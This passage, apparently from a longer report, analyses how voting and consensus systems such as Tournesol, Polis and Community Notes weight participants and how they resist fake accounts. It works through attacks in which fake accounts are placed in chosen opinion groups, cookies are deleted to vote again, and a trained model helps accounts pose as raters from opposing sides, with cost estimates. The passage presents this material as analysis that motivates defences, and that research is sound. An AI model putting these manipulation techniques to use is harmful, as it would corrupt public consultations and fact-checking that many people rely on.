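The developer can also limit how far any one account can move the result. This matters for projects such as Tournesol, where volunteers judge online videos and most videos get few votes. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), which has a coauthor who works for Tournesol, proposes a rule under which removing one voter changes no score by more than a chosen limit $L$. Under this rule, $F$ attackers can move a score by at most $F\cdot L$.

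Neither the mean nor the median has this property. If only one person has scored a video, both simply equal that person's score. One of the building blocks that Allouah and colleagues propose is a modified median, which chooses the score $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the score that voter $n$ gives. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can pull it away by at most $L$.

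Suppose $L$ is 1 and five honest people give a video a score of −50. Eight attackers then give it 100. The ordinary median jumps from −50 to 100, while the modified one rises eight points, from −5 to 3.

The example also shows a drawback of the rule, which gave the video only −5 although five honest people agreed on −50. Allouah and colleagues therefore add a second building block, which equals the ordinary mean once enough people vote. With scores between −100 and 100 and a limit of 1, this takes 800 voters. They conjecture that no rule with such a limit can guarantee that the shared preferences of a majority prevail when each person scores only a few items.

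The limit applies to each account, so someone with 40 accounts can still move a score by 40 points. If accounts have different voting weights, the limit scales with the weight, so an account with five times the weight can move a score by five points. Capping each account's influence makes the possible effect of an attack predictable, but the developer still has to decide which accounts should get a vote.

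### Groups inferred from votes

Some systems give small groups more influence without asking anyone which group they belong to. The best known is Polis, an online tool that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for public consultations. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements shown one at a time. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into groups. Gelauff (2026) notes in *It Takes Three to Converse* that Anthropic used Polis with about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language model.

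Polis then looks for statements that every group supports. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the software estimates each group's support as

$$\frac{\text{agreeing votes}+1}{\text{all votes}+2}$$

and multiplies the estimates together. The size of the groups doesn't enter the formula, so a vote usually moves the result more in a small group than in a large one. Members of small groups thus get extra influence without making a status claim.

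Scoring a statement by multiplying each group's level of support can favour a statement with uneven support over one that the groups support equally. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one group has 70 percent of the participants, the other has 30 percent, and 60 percent of all participants support a statement. If support is 60 percent in both groups, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group supports the statement but only 43 percent of the large group does, the product is 0.43. The platform Remesh instead uses the lowest level of support in any group, which favours the evenly supported statement.

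An attacker can exploit either formula by getting their accounts placed in the group that opposes the statement. Suppose a Polis conversation has two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20. If 72 people in the large group and four in the small one support a statement, its score is 0.20. If an attacker then adds 20 accounts that support the statement but otherwise vote like the large group, the score rises to 0.21. If the accounts otherwise vote like the small group, it rises to 0.53.

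Fake accounts can also block a statement. Suppose 90 percent of each group supports it, giving it a score of 0.77. If 20 fake accounts vote so differently from everyone else that the software puts them in a third group, and all 20 reject the statement, its score falls to 0.03.

These examples assume that the software puts the accounts where the attacker wants them. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how hard this is on Polis, but several features make an attempt easier. Gelauff found that the software identifies participants by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes it can count as a new person. A participant generally needs to cast only seven votes to be placed in a group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results while the conversation is still running, which could help an attacker adjust their votes.

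An auditor would have trouble finding out afterwards what happened, because the software updates the groups repeatedly, starting each time from the previous result, and the published data include only the last state. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, and in 42 of them he got a different number of groups from the one published. He had started with data from 271 conversations and excluded two because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, but those are only the cases he noticed and don't show how common manipulation is.

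The groups can also misrepresent honest people. Polis always reports between two and five groups, so a small minority may not get its own group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that some people may be in a group whose average opinion is far from theirs, and that the method for drawing the map was not designed for yes-or-no data.

Blair and colleagues propose avoiding fixed groups. One of their measures scores a statement by how much its supporters disagree with each other about other statements. In tests on real votes, it was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method was. The measure is anonymous, but an attacker could open pairs of accounts that disagree about everything except the statement they want to promote.

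### Faking agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes places people on a scale instead of dividing them into groups. The algorithm estimates a viewpoint $f_u$ for each rater and $f_n$ for each note, which in practice often reflects political orientation. It then models each rating as

$$\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The product $f_uf_n$ is positive when rater and note lean the same way, so it accounts for the support that people give to their own side. X shows a note only if $i_n$, the part that shared viewpoints do not explain, is above about 0.40.

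One can picture this as drawing a line through the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom. The height of the line in the middle determines how helpful the note seems. If five raters at −0.4 all rate a note 1 and five at 0.4 all rate it 0, the height in the middle is 0.5. Five fake accounts at −0.4 that also rate it 1 change nothing, because the algorithm already expects that side to like the note. At 0.4, the same five accounts raise the height to 0.75. (The real algorithm also penalises large estimates, which this example ignores.)

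Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested how an attacker could get accounts onto both sides. They trained a model to predict from a note's text which side would like it. In a simulation with real data from X, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The algorithm placed them across most of the scale, from −0.4 to 0.4. The accounts could then all support the same note while looking like people who normally disagree.

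Up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores would have needed fewer than ten such ratings each to pass the threshold. That figure assumes attackers can place accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. Within the range the simulated accounts reached, the share was 7.0 percent. Among all notes below the threshold, it was 27.2 percent, since many were already close. None of the notes the algorithm had rated as clearly unhelpful could pass with so few ratings.

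Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about \$30.50 per note, with \$30 for ten accounts with verified phone numbers and 50 cents for the time spent on ten ratings. The estimate doesn't seem to include the earlier ratings that give the accounts their viewpoints. At the same 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of the ten accounts would add \$50.

The simulation covered only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The rating requirement helps little here, because the fake accounts are already on both sides. Selvam and colleagues also considered stricter requirements for opening an account, but these would shut out legitimate contributors.

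The researchers preferred to limit attackers' choice of which notes to rate. X now calculates a second score from ratings it has requested from contributors, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about \$3,000. The researchers calculated these figures rather than measuring real attacks, and four of them work on Community Notes. But the principle is sound, and it also applies to the medication poll. If the developer invites a random sample instead of publishing a link, an attacker needs many accounts to get a few invited.

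Suppressing a whole class of notes takes far more accounts than promoting a single note. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, raters who marked down helpful notes from only one side could block at least 90 percent of those notes when such raters made up 5 to 19 percent of the total, while notes from the other side appeared as usual. Fewer accounts were needed when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 5 percent would be roughly 58,000 accounts, or \$173,000 a month at \$3 each. Even with only honest raters, the simulated system failed to publish a large share of the helpful notes.

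### Matching the method to the reason for weighting

Tests work well for weighting votes by expertise if the question has a correct answer and participants can't get help. Participants' past records also work well if later facts show who was right. If the developer can judge people only by whether they agreed with others, a record measures conformity as much as knowledge.

Voting patterns work well for identifying groups of people with similar opinions, such as political leaning or concern about climate change, which documents can't prove. They are much less useful for identifying ethnicity or disability, because members of these groups disagree with each other about most things. Polis also leaves out statements about who people are, such as "I have this illness", when it forms groups.

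Affectedness is the hardest to infer. Suppose the medication poll has five questions, and on each one 80 percent of patients and 40 percent of healthy people say yes, independently of their other answers. The developer gives extra weight to everyone who says yes to all five. About 66 of the 200 patients do so, but so do about 100 of the 9,800 healthy participants. Most of the extra weight would go to healthy people who share the patients' typical opinions, and two thirds of the patients would get none because they said no at least once. Anyone who knew which answers earned extra weight could also give those answers to get it.

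A test wouldn't identify the patients either. A pharmacist could answer questions about the illness better than someone diagnosed last week, although the decision affects the patient more. Long participation in a patients' forum shows interest in the illness, but carers, researchers and drug companies are interested in it too.

Vouching comes closest, because members of a support group often know who is ill. But the patient has to be known to the group, and the developer has to trust the group's members much as it would trust a clinic that issues credentials.
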